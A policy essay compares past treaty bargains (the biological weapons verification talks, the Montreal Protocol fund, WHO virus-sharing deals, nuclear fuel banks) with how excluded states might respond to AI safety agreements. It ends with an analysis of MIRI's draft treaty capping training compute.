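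By 24 July, however, over 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had accepted Tóth's text as a basis for finishing the work. Rissanen (2001), in *A Turning Point to Nowhere?*, reports that they included Iran, Cuba and India, though the text met few of their demands on exports. The United States rejected the text the next day.

The sudden agreement may not have been sincere. Everyone expected the American rejection, and some diplomats suspected that others had endorsed the text to score "cheap points" without risk. Willingness to negotiate from a text is also a much weaker commitment than willingness to sign it. Mahley quoted one delegation's demand, made that same week, that export clubs dissolve once the protocol took effect.

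Ward concludes that the talks would have failed even without the American decision. He may be right, but this conclusion also spares his own government most of the blame, and the chemical weapons negotiations are evidence against it. Ward himself notes that China and the more radical developing states also challenged the chairman's text in those negotiations, then settled after winning more concessions. They already disliked the Australia Group at the time. But the United States wanted a chemical treaty with inspections, and had proposed very intrusive inspections in 1984.

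So the American refusal was enough to end the biological talks. The access dispute took up years of negotiating time and gave states that feared inspectors a more respectable reason to delay. It might also have been enough to end the talks, but nobody found out whether Iran or India would have blocked a protocol that the United States was ready to sign.

The other states could have finished the protocol without the United States but decided not to. Rissanen reports that many diplomats thought it would be meaningless without the United States, which had the world's largest biotechnology industry. They also expected China and Russia to stay out if the United States did. An AI safety agreement would depend even more on the United States, since most of the compute is there.

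Two of the nine states that demanded new export rules later joined the Australia Group, which they had criticised. Mexico joined in 2013 and India in 2018. As with India and the missile regime, they had probably objected partly because they were outside the group that made the decisions.

### The working group since 2022

Members of the biological treaty did not agree to discuss verification seriously again until 2022, when they set up a new working group. The group also covers cooperation under Article X, and it too works by consensus. By its August 2026 session, it had a nearly complete draft report. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) puts the share of text agreed formally or informally at 93.5%. In December 2025, only about half had been formally agreed. These figures overstate the progress, because the remaining text contains some of the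 hardest disputes and no state is bound by any part until all of them accept the whole.

On cooperation, the draft would create a permanent mechanism to help members use biology peacefully, with a small steering group and a trust fund. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the original idea was for all members to pay a set share into the fund, but contributions are now to be voluntary. The United States objected to taking money from donors that are not members of the treaty, such as the European Union. The Netherlands said it probably wouldn't contribute if the EU could not.

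Delegates agreed on a paragraph about export restrictions after rewriting it to recall what earlier conferences had said. The new wording let them move on without settling the disagreement, and one part of the text remained open. Exporters still insist on deciding for themselves whether to refuse an export, while some importers still want a way to challenge refusals.

The draft would set up another working group to discuss possible verification measures, so even full agreement would not start inspections. The United States questioned whether any future arrangement should be legally binding, and India wanted it to apply equally to all members. Most delegations supported the overall direction, but Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and either could block the report.

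The final session was scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, before a conference of all members in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process could collapse if the session ended without agreement. Some delegates have privately suggested moving the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so developing states would lose the promise of cooperation they have spent decades trying to enforce.

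Some smaller delegations, often with only one person available, said they could not follow all the parallel meetings in August. They had a formal veto over the report but too few people to help write much of it.

The United States has also proposed using AI to verify compliance with the biological weapons treaty. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his government would develop a verification system that everyone could trust. The United States and Germany held an event in August 2026 on using AI tools to help implement the treaty, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. If the system ran on American models, states without much compute would struggle to check its findings.

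### Equal bans and unequal limits

Both weapons treaties forbid the same thing to every member, and states face unequal treatment mainly in trade. An AI safety agreement could also be unequal in its central rule, for example by licensing existing frontier developers to train the largest models and forbidding other countries' companies to start. An excluded state would then have a stronger complaint than Iran or India could make about the chemical treaty, because the states that wrote the rule would have exempted their own developers from it.

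A cap on training that also bound American and Chinese companies would be more like the chemical weapons ban. The immediate burden would fall mostly on the states with the most compute, just as the burden of destroying chemical stockpiles fell mostly on the United States and Russia. But a state that hoped to build frontier models later might still see an equal cap as preserving the leaders' advantage, especially if the leaders could keep using the models they had already trained.

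Such a cap would also remove some peaceful benefits along with the danger, because one training run can produce a model that helps to design both medicines and pathogens. A government with few scientists of its own may value those benefits highly. The chemical treaty, by contrast, judges most chemicals by their purpose, so a factory may make thiodiglycol for ink but not for mustard gas.

An AI safety agreement could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade limits by allowing members to sell advanced chips only to other members. The limits would attract excluded states only if members could actually buy the chips. If the United States kept its own licensing rules and went on refusing some members, it would recreate the dispute over the Australia Group.

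## Ozone and influenza agreements that poorer states first resisted

China and India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of a dangerous bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO). Although neither dispute was about arms control, in both, poorer states withheld cooperation because they thought the terms were unequal, and richer states then offered better ones.

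### Why China and India stayed out

The Montreal Protocol mainly restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. Its first version required industrialised countries to halve their use by about 2000. Those countries had released most of the CFCs already in the atmosphere. China and India used very little per person, but millions of their households were about to buy their first refrigerator.

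At a conference in London in March 1989, both governments said that the substitutes cost more and that industrialised countries should pay for the switch. They indicated that they would find it hard to sign until there was a fund for this. They also wanted the technology to make the substitutes, since a few Western chemical companies held most of the patents.

The 1987 text already offered poorer countries more time as an incentive to join. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay its obligations by ten years. edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs* explains that these countries needed the time to find money and introduce alternatives. China and India easily qualified. But the delay only postponed the cost, and a country that built CFC factories during those ten years would have to close them afterwards.

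The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out. From January 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members, and limits on exports to non-members followed in 1993. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, the aim was to stop companies from moving production to countries outside the treaty. INFLIBNET's *Montreal Protocol, 1987*, an Indian teaching text, describes the trade ban as a way to compel states to join. China and India made their own CFCs, so they could manage without imports.

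They also had something to bargain with. Together they had about 2 billion people in 1990. If both had come to use CFCs at the treaty's threshold for developing countries:

2 billion people × 0.3 kg = 600,000 tonnes a year

*The road ahead*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, puts 1986 consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals at about 1.16 million tonnes, weighted by the damage they do. So the two countries could eventually have offset about half of everyone else's cuts, even at a level of use the treaty treated as low.

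### The London fund

In June 1990 the treaty's members met in London and agreed to end all use of CFCs by 2000, with ten more years for developing countries. They also created the Multilateral Fund. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if further countries joined. Negotiators intended the extra money for China and India, at about $40 million each. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the United States would pay a quarter of the total.

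China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. The fund had paid out about $1.5 billion by late 2002, according to CSRwire, and the total has since passed $4 billion.

UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* commits the fund to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance. If a non-polluting refrigerator factory costs $5 million and one using CFCs would have cost $4 million, the fund owes $1 million. The amendment also acknowledges that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations will depend on money and technology from richer members. A developing country that doesn't receive enough can notify the other members that it is unable to comply, and they can't start proceedings against it until they have met to discuss the problem. The biological weapons treaty promises peaceful exchange but gives developing countries no similar remedy.

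Developing countries also gained a share of control. Rich and poor members hold equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, as UNEP's *Multilateral Fund* explains, so donors can't decide alone which projects to support.

The money depends on results, and the Multilateral Fund (2005) describes independent checks and penalties for countries that miss their targets. As the participation test suggests, such payments give a state a reason to keep complying after it has signed, but they don't prevent all cheating. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They detected the emissions by sampling air far from any factory, but an illegal training run would leave no such trace.

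### Money, trade limits or cheap substitutes?

Much of the evidence suggests that money persuaded poorer states to join the Montreal Protocol. Only 21 developing countries had ratified it when the fund's secretariat opened in January 1991. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that 17 countries had joined since the London meeting a year earlier, though it doesn't separate rich countries from poor ones. Down To Earth calls the fund "pivotal" in winning over developing nations. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) attributes the treaty's success to the negotiations that produced the fund and the guidelines for transferring substitute technology.

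However, three years after joining, India had received just over $10 million, or 0.5% of the roughly $2 billion it had expected, according to *The phase continues* (Sharma, 1995). Four years later, India Environment Portal's *Ozone protection* reports, the fund had paid $876 million to 110 countries and India was still unhappy with its share. Yet India remained a member. Staying was easy at first because developing countries did not have to freeze their CFC use until July 1999, and leaving would have meant giving up any claim to later payments. India may also have cared more about the fund's promise to cover its costs than about the first few payments.

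The trade limits probably mattered more to small countries that imported all their CFCs. But the limits would have been weak while China and India stayed outside, because those two could have sold CFCs to other non-members. Once they joined, a small country that stayed out had few places left to buy from. So the money offered to China and India also strengthened the penalty for other countries that stayed out.

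The trade limits can't fully explain why China and India joined, since both countries stayed out while the original limits were already in the text. The London meeting both tightened those limits and created the fund, according to ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, so it is hard to separate their effects. India was also a large CFC producer and stood to lose export customers as its neighbours joined.

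Cheap substitutes made the bargain affordable. Chemical companies and their customers replaced CFCs in many uses faster than they had expected, and some switches, such as cleaning circuit boards with water, saved money. The planned end of CFC production in rich countries also meant that foreign suppliers would soon stop making equipment that used the gases. If substitutes had stayed expensive, $240 million would have covered only a fraction of the costs. But China and India still considered substitutes expensive when they were deciding whether to join, so falling prices are a better explanation for states' compliance than for these two countries' decisions to sign.

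### Why Indonesia withheld its virus samples

Since the 1950s, laboratories around the world had sent influenza samples to WHO's network, which passed suitable strains to vaccine companies without charge. WHO needed the samples to track changes in the viruses. Countries did not have to sign a treaty, and those that supplied samples had no claim on the vaccines.

By 2006 Indonesia had one of the worst outbreaks of H5N1, a bird flu that kills about half of the people known to have caught it. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler 2008) describes how an Australian company then developed a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had given to WHO. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without asking the countries that supplied them. Indonesia expected to be unable to afford the resulting vaccines, and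 late in 2006 it stopped sharing samples.

Indonesia demanded a legally binding agreement on benefits, including access to vaccines, and attention to patents. In March 2007 the United States and Japan agreed to give six developing countries, including Indonesia, $18 million towards making and stockpiling vaccines. Indonesia still refused to share virus samples. An equal split would have given each country only $3 million, so the refusal doesn't show that more money would have failed.

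Indonesia argued that it owned the viruses found on its territory, drawing on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which lets states control access to their genetic resources. Fidler finds the comparison awkward, because that treaty protects plants and animals that a country wants to conserve, while Indonesia was trying to get rid of the virus. The United States replied that withholding samples would violate the revised International Health Regulations, WHO's binding rules on disease outbreaks. But those rules require states to share "public health information" and don't expressly require them to share samples.

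Nobody settled the legal question, and Indonesia still had the viruses. In May 2007, WHO's members passed a resolution asking for a vaccine stockpile and new terms for sharing viruses. Fidler concludes that the bargain showed other states that withholding samples works. That September, Indonesia shared samples from two fatal cases but kept its demands.

Indonesia's refusal was dangerous because, if H5N1 had begun to spread easily between people, Indonesians would have been among the first to suffer from a delayed warning. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, a 2007 article, calls the refusal potentially dangerous for global health but notes that other developing nations supported Indonesia's position.

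### What the 2011 framework gave

WHO's members still disagreed in 2009. Developing countries wanted the standard contract for sharing samples to specify benefits and deal with patents, while developed countries wanted it to cover neither, according to *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders*. In 2011, more than four years after Indonesia's refusal, the members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

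A company outside WHO's laboratory network must sign a binding contract with WHO before it can receive samples, even though the framework itself isn't a treaty. A vaccine maker chooses its commitments from a list that includes donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line and reserving at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also contribute a total of $28 million a year, and WHO spends most of it on preparing poorer countries for a pandemic.

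WHO then distributes the vaccines according to need, so Indonesia gained no special claim to them, and countries that have never supplied a sample can also benefit.

In the interview *One world, one health*, the virologist Malik Peiris calls the framework a start that has not fully solved the problem. He also credits it with getting vaccines to developing countries in the 2009 influenza pandemic, but those vaccines were donated, and the framework did not exist until two years later. No influenza pandemic has occurred since then, so nobody knows whether companies will deliver on time when their own governments demand the same doses.

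Technology has also weakened the bargain, because a state that relies on controlling a physical object can lose its leverage when others no longer need that object. A vaccine developer can now often work from a virus's genetic sequence, sent by email, instead of a physical sample. *Navigating the policy landscape*, a 2026 review, explains that the framework's definition of biological materials leaves out sequence data, so sharing a sequence does not trigger the same contract. According to *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole*, WHO has also probably had less bargaining power with companies than developing states had hoped.

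### The Pandemic Agreement's unfinished annex

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after COVID-19, which extends the same kind of bargain beyond influenza. Under Article 12, published in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), each participating manufacturer would sign a binding contract to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, medicines and tests during a pandemic. The manufacturer would donate at least 10% of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices.

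The members left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and states can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished. The members haven't agreed, for example, on what counts as an affordable price. Indonesia has proposed defining it as the verified cost of production plus a capped profit margin, according to the South Centre (2025), a research organisation for developing countries.

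The main dispute is over how early users of pathogen samples and data must accept binding obligations. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares two proposals. Under the Africa Group's plan, countries or regions would keep control of samples and raw data, users would accept binding obligations early, and manufacturers would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract before getting access. The European Union would instead connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with more flexible ways to obtain data. It worries that strict contracts from the earliest stage of research would slow scientists down, burden small companies and tempt users to bypass the system.

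The order matters to the countries supplying the viruses because they have little left to bargain with after publishing a sequence. Developed countries also want to let people use sequences anonymously, according to the Hindustan Times article *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Anonymous use could make it hard for WHO to work out which company owed what.

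Developing countries have stayed fairly united. More than 80 states submitted draft contracts in December 2025. At the September 2026 session, groups from Africa, Asia and the Caribbean all asked for legal certainty (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Indonesia spoke for the Group for Equity, an alliance of 33 countries that includes China, India and Brazil. In November it said that "no country wants its response to the next pandemics to depend on charity" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

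The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without an agreed annex. Negotiators reported significant progress and plan three more sessions between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Their deadline is May 2027, a year later than planned. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to hurry when so much was at stake. The United States had withdrawn from the process before the 2025 text was finished, so even a completed annex would not bind it.

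An AI safety agreement could face the same problem if its drafters settled the safety duties first and left benefits for an annex. Excluded states might adopt the main text but refuse to bring it into force, which would be sensible because they would have less bargaining power once the duties applied.

### Would the ozone terms work for AI?

The Multilateral Fund mainly reduced the cost of compliance (C). An AI fund would have few such costs to cover in most excluded states, because they have no frontier developer to restrain. It could pay for officials, inspectors and reporting systems, but making it cheap to join would not give a government much reason to do so. Drafters would probably also need to offer access to compute or AI systems (A).

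Delayed obligations would be riskier in AI than they were for ozone. CFCs do their damage gradually, so the Montreal Protocol could allow developing countries some extra emissions for ten years. But one dangerous model trained during a grace period could do serious harm, and copies of it could spread afterwards. A safer version would let newcomers build and use models below a fixed limit from the first day, but give no one a grace period for exceeding it.

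### What excluded states could withhold

China and India could threaten to emit ozone-depleting chemicals in the future, and Indonesia could withhold influenza viruses that WHO wanted immediately. In both cases, the other side had no good way to get what it needed without these countries' cooperation. The table lists the closest equivalents to this leverage for excluded states in AI.

| What a state could withhold | Who could do so | How drafters might respond |
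|---|---|---|
| Legal access to data centres on its territory | Host countries such as Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil | Stop new chip deliveries and move work elsewhere |
| Restraint in building advanced AI later | India and other large states with AI ambitions | Restrict chips while there are few other suppliers |
| Action against dangerous models that people copy and run locally | Almost any state with some computing power | Prevent leaks and limit what developers publish |
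| Minerals or energy | States with large supplies | Buy from other countries |
| A vote for global rules | All excluded states, especially as a group | Make an agreement among fewer states |

Malaysia's position is the closest to Indonesia's, because foreign inspectors would need its consent to enter a data centre there. But the United States can cut off Malaysia's supply of new chips, and nobody could take H5N1 away from Indonesia. Malaysia's leverage is therefore strongest over the chips it already has, and that leverage will shrink as the chips age. American companies also own some of the data centres, so the US government could ask them for information directly.

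India is in a weaker bargaining position than it was in 1990, when it made CFCs using decades-old chemistry, because it can't currently make advanced AI chips. But it has a large market and many engineers, and it may not depend on American chips forever, so other states still have a reason to want it in an agreement that must last.

Most excluded states have much less to offer individually. The ozone fund still paid 110 countries, though only a few could have done much damage by staying out. GRID-Arendal's *Recipients and contributors countries of the Multilateral Fund* explains that larger producers and users received more, but all developing members received some help. Smaller states benefited because the general rules that China and India won also applied to them.

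Excluded states may find it harder to repeat this in AI, because chip suppliers can make separate deals with the few governments they need. The UAE already has its own American chip rule. If Malaysia and India accepted similar arrangements, the remaining states would lose the members of their group with the most to withhold. Those states could not count on China to replace them. China bargained alongside India over ozone and belongs to the Group for Equity in the pandemic talks, but it would probably help draft an AI agreement.

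## Nuclear fuel guarantees as a substitute for national enrichment

Since the mid-2000s, nuclear suppliers have offered other states a guaranteed supply of reactor fuel, hoping to dissuade them from building their own enrichment plants, which can make material for bombs as well as for reactors. Many developing states resisted these offers because they suspected that they would lose the right to enrich if they accepted. Some draft AI agreements similarly offer states supervised access to compute in place of owning chips.

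### Who may enrich uranium

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five members as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy for states that keep these promises, and it commits members to exchange equipment and knowledge. The treaty doesn't mention enrichment, but most developing states think the right includes it.

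About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type of atom that splits easily. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and bombs usually need around 90%. Enrichment plants raise the share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, and the same centrifuges can reach 90%. Reaching 5% takes about two-thirds of the work of reaching 90%, so a state that enriches its own reactor fuel has already learned the hardest part of making bomb material.

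Horner and Meier report in *Talks on Fuel Bank Stalled at IAEA* that Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, warned in September 2009 that states that had mastered enrichment could build weapons within months if they changed their minds. Suppliers wanted few states to enrich, even for peaceful purposes, because a later government might misuse the plant or sell the technology.

### The offers

In February 2004, President George W. Bush proposed reliable fuel for states that would "renounce" enrichment and reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. He also wanted suppliers to stop selling the equipment to any state that didn't already have a working plant. Potential recipients complained, and American officials eventually dropped the demand. An expert group that ElBaradei had convened suggested in 2005 that the IAEA might run a fuel bank, according to the Acronym Institute.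 Several more proposals followed:

- **Supplier guarantees.** In 2006 six governments, including those of the United States and Russia, proposed that enrichment companies cover for one another if one of them stopped deliveries for political reasons.
- **A US-led partnership.** Under the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, also launched in 2006, states with advanced plants would supply fuel to other states and take it back after use. The recipients would not enrich or reprocess.
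- **Fuel reserves.** The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, pledged $50 million in 2006 for a reserve that the IAEA would own, if member states added $100 million. Russia offered to keep a separate reserve of 120 tonnes at Angarsk in Siberia.

Horner and Meier observe that every proposal came from a current or potential supplier, while the states that might have used the fuel were mostly indifferent or critical.

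### Why developing states objected

The G-77 (2009), the main group of developing countries at the UN, gave the fullest list of objections in a statement to the IAEA's board that June. It rejected any attempt to discourage a peaceful technology because of its "alleged sensitivity" and insisted that every state had a sovereign right to develop enrichment.

It also doubted that the fuel would help much in an emergency. The reserves would hold low-enriched uranium, but a reactor needs finished fuel assemblies, and the reactor's manufacturer usually owns their design. A country with no fuel factory would still have to find a company to make the assemblies. The plans also offered nothing to countries whose reactors run on natural uranium.

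Another worry was that a supplier government could cut off deliveries for political reasons and also block the reserve from replacing them. It could claim that the problem was technical or commercial, so that the reserve's conditions would not apply, and then lobby inside the IAEA against releasing the fuel.

The group also objected to the eligibility rule, which barred a state from buying from the reserve while the board was considering a report on that state's compliance with inspections. Some past reports had responded to mere allegations, so an accusation might be enough for a state to lose access.

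Some of these objections were practical, and suppliers could have met them by adding a fuel factory or an independent judge. The complaint about rights was harder to settle because the suppliers did want fewer states to enrich uranium. Charles Curtis, NTI's president, acknowledged deep suspicions that the fuel bank was a "first step" towards limiting states' rights by law.

### Two votes at the IAEA

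The IAEA's 35-member board discussed the NTI and Russian plans in June 2009 and agreed only to keep talking. The board normally decides by consensus, but in November Russia asked for a vote on its reserve. The board approved it by 23 votes to 8, with three abstentions, according to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*. On 3 December 2010, the board approved the IAEA's own bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions.

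The table shows how the 11 states that had opposed the Russian reserve or abstained on it responded to the IAEA bank. It uses the voting record in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*.

| State | Russian reserve, 2009 | IAEA bank, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, Venezuela | Against | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Against | Absent |
| Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia | Against | No longer on the board |
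| India, Kenya | Abstained | In favour |
| Turkey | Abstained | No longer on the board |

None of the eight opponents became a supporter. India became a supporter, but it can't use the bank because it has never joined the NPT and keeps some nuclear facilities closed to inspectors. It told the board it would like to take part as a supplier, so its vote is weak evidence that buyers liked the offer.

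The bank's final text addressed the main objection by stating that access to the fuel "shall not require giving up the right" to build or expand a national fuel cycle, which includes enrichment. The board had made a similar promise about the Russian reserve a year earlier, and eight states had voted against that reserve anyway. So the promise may have been necessary, but it can't explain why the opposition disappeared.

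In March 2011 the board that had approved the IAEA fuel bank also approved a British-backed guarantee that left the supplier in control. The supplier's government would promise not to interrupt enrichment services for non-commercial reasons. AFP (2011) reported 26 votes in favour, eight abstentions and none against. Peru and Singapore were the only supporters of the bank that abstained this time. Supplier control therefore seems to have lost only two votes, which suggests that IAEA ownership of the fuel does little to explain support for the bank.

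How supporters handled the votes probably mattered more. Some governments had felt rushed in 2009. The United States then lobbied heavily for the IAEA bank, and several strong opponents rotated off the board.

### A reserve that nobody has used

The bank opened in October 2019, almost nine years after the vote, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA, which owns the fuel, says the bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. That is about enough to fill one large reactor once.

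NucNet, a nuclear news agency, puts the total funding at $150 million, which should cover 20 years of operation. Besides NTI's $50 million, the United States pledged $49.5 million, the European Union up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kazakhstan also contributed and hosts the site.

A state can buy the fuel only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it can't get fuel any other way. It must accept inspections of all its nuclear material and have no compliance question before the IAEA's board. According to an IAEA fact sheet, the buyer pays the full cost of restocking, so the donors' money protects against a disruption but doesn't subsidize the fuel.

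No state appears to have drawn on the reserve. In August 2024, the Ulba plant said that nobody had requested fuel since the bank opened (The Astana Times, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, 2024). In January 2026, Kazakhstanskaya Pravda (2026) reported that the store was still full, with 60 cylinders.

The bank's designers expected states to use it rarely, so this doesn't make it a failure. It is harder to tell whether the bank has discouraged any state from enriching uranium, because a government it persuaded looks the same from outside as one that never wanted an enrichment plant.

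Even Kazakhstan does not plan to rely on the international reserve it hosts. In November 2026 the head of its atomic energy agency announced a national uranium reserve for the country's exclusive use, with spare fuel assemblies at each future power plant, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to create 100-year uranium reserve for future nuclear power plants* (2026). Kazakhstan is a major uranium producer, so it can be more independent than most countries. But its plan suggests that a government will want its own stock if it can get one, even if it hosts an international one.

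### The Emirates give up enrichment

The UAE accepted an explicit ban on enrichment and reprocessing on its territory, the restriction that critics of the fuel bank feared. It signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in January 2009, and the two governments then reopened the text, mainly to add the ban. They signed the new version in May, and it took effect in December for 30 years. The U.S. Government's *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009) contains the text and a statement by President Obama describing the ban as the first of its kind in such an agreement.

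In return, American companies could sell the UAE reactors, fuel and technology. The UAE's foreign minister expected access to "significant capabilities and experience", according to NucNet's *UAE and US Sign 123 Agreement on Nuclear Energy*. But the promise of fuel is fairly weak, because the United States only has to "endeavor" to take "necessary and feasible" steps to keep the supply reliable.

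If the UAE seriously breaks the agreement, for example by enriching uranium, the United States can demand the return of equipment and fuel, paying their market value, and terminate the agreement with 90 days' notice. Even without a breach, it can require the UAE to send nuclear material abroad in exceptional circumstances that raise proliferation concerns.

The agreement gives the UAE some protection. The United States promised not to use its powers over enrichment and reprocessing for commercial advantage. If it gives another non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East better terms, the UAE can ask for talks on matching them. The agreement also leaves the UAE's NPT rights unaffected, so the UAE keeps the right to enrich in principle while promising not to do so on its own territory.

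The UAE found these terms acceptable partly because it had no enrichment plant and had already announced, in March 2008, that it would rely on imported fuel. It also received a large benefit quickly. Ten days after the agreement took effect, it chose a South Korean group to build four reactors based partly on American technology. The reactors now supply about a quarter of its electricity.

Obama hoped the agreement would become a model for the region, but its appeal was limited. Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had made similar preliminary commitments in 2008, according to Arms Control Today, yet Saudi ministers have since said they want to enrich uranium. Jordan voted for the IAEA fuel bank in 2010 but resisted a binding ban on enrichment in its own talks with the United States.

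### Receiving a service and keeping a right

A state with a fuel guarantee depends on others to keep supplying the fuel. The right to enrich lets the state try to supply itself if that supply stops or becomes too expensive. A government may therefore value the right even if it has no plans to use it, because the possibility of enriching later gives it some leverage over suppliers.

| Offer | Must the recipient give up enrichment? | Who controls the supply? | What can block or end it? |
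|---|---|---|---|
| Bush proposal, 2004 | Yes | Existing suppliers | A decision to enrich |
| Russian reserve, 2009 | No | Russia, until the IAEA takes ownership at the port | An open compliance question at the IAEA |
| IAEA bank, 2010 | No | The IAEA | An open compliance question at the IAEA |
| UAE agreement, 2009 | Yes | The United States and other sellers | A serious breach, or exceptional security concerns |

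In the participation test, renouncing enrichment adds to a state's cost of compliance (C). The UAE gave up little by renouncing it, but Brazil would have given up a lot because it already had enrichment technology. Renouncing enrichment also reduces a state's outside option (O) in later years, when it might otherwise build a plant if it were unhappy with its supplier. Governments that think ahead should therefore ask for more in return than the current price of fuel.

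The IAEA fuel bank is easy for states to accept because it leaves their right to enrich intact, but a state can buy from the bank and still enrich. The ban in the UAE agreement does more to prevent the spread of enrichment, but it appeals mainly to states that had little interest in enriching. A supplier would probably have to offer much more than backup fuel to persuade a government more intent on enriching.

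### Would rented compute be more acceptable?

Renting compute doesn't require a state to renounce anything. The November 2026 chip rule pushes Malaysian companies towards renting, but Malaysia has neither promised to forgo a national data centre nor received a guarantee of supply.

No treaty recognises a right to own AI chips, so excluded states have no equivalent of the NPT's Article IV to defend. Drafters could add such a right to a safety agreement by stating that members that rent compute remain free to build their own. This would answer part of the fairness complaint, but it would not oblige anyone to sell them the chips. NPT members have a similar problem, since the states that make centrifuges rarely export them.

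Control of supply would be a bigger concern for compute than for nuclear fuel. A reactor can run for a year or more between refuellings, and its operator can store spare fuel, so a government has time to find another seller. A cloud provider can close an account in minutes. It may also be able to learn what a customer is training, while a fuel supplier learns little from a reactor that it couldn't guess. If compute use were supervised, customers would have to accept that exposure as a condition of access.

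An international body could own the compute instead, as the IAEA owns the fuel in Oskemen. But uranium keeps for decades in a steel cylinder, while AI chips become outdated within several years, so the body would have to keep replacing them. The bank's budget would not go far either. At roughly $30,000 for an H100:

$150 million ÷ $30,000 = 5,000 chips

That is a tenth of what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a single middle-group country, and electricity, buildings and staff would cost extra. Member states would also need engineers and data to use the chips, much as buyers of low-enriched uranium need a factory to make it into fuel.

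Protection from a cut-off would be the hardest condition to meet. Drafters could answer the G-77's objections in the agreement's text by letting an independent panel decide who qualifies and by requiring more than an accusation to suspend a member. But the panel would still depend on whoever supplied the replacement chips. The IAEA filled its bank with uranium from a Kazakh company and a French one, so it had another supplier if either government had withdrawn its support. A compute bank would have no comparable alternative to American chips.

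## Proposed AI treaties that offer compute in return for joining

Since 2023, researchers have drafted several agreements that would let a state buy or use AI chips if it accepted limits on how it used them. No government has adopted one, so the drafts show what their authors think excluded states would accept. Most of those authors work in the United States or Britain.

### A draft led by the United States and China

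Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, and believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, could kill everyone if developers built it with current methods. They want to halt progress towards it, perhaps for decades.

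The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in mid-2025, took about three times as many. The ban would therefore bind American and Chinese companies first, and the draft acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead. Like the chemical weapons treaty, the draft bans the same thing for everyone.

But the draft's lower limits would also affect states with little compute. A government would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000, and open it to monitoring. Anyone planning a training run above 10²² operations, about a week of computing on 16 H100s, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A Kenyan university with a modest cluster could need permission from two foreign governments to train a medium-sized model. In the participation test, these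 limits raise the cost of compliance (C) for states that a limit on frontier models alone would barely affect.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council and would at first be its only members. The Council would decide by consensus, approve surprise inspections and amend the agreement. Other countries in the agreement could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them, and its own amendments would bind every country as soon as Council members agreed. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that the two countries dominate AI and that a small council can act quickly. They expect it might later admit states with great power or particular leverage over AI. Council members would pay the regular budget, so poorer states would avoid one cost of joining.

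In return, members could buy chips from each other with a presumption of approval, but no member would have to sell. Each purchase of chipmaking machines would need the Council's consent, so a member might never be able to make its own chips. MIRI recommends more generous terms in a later article, including supervised use of the coalition's computing clusters, technical help, and help with monitoring costs for poorer countries. The draft's articles on chips don't promise any of these.

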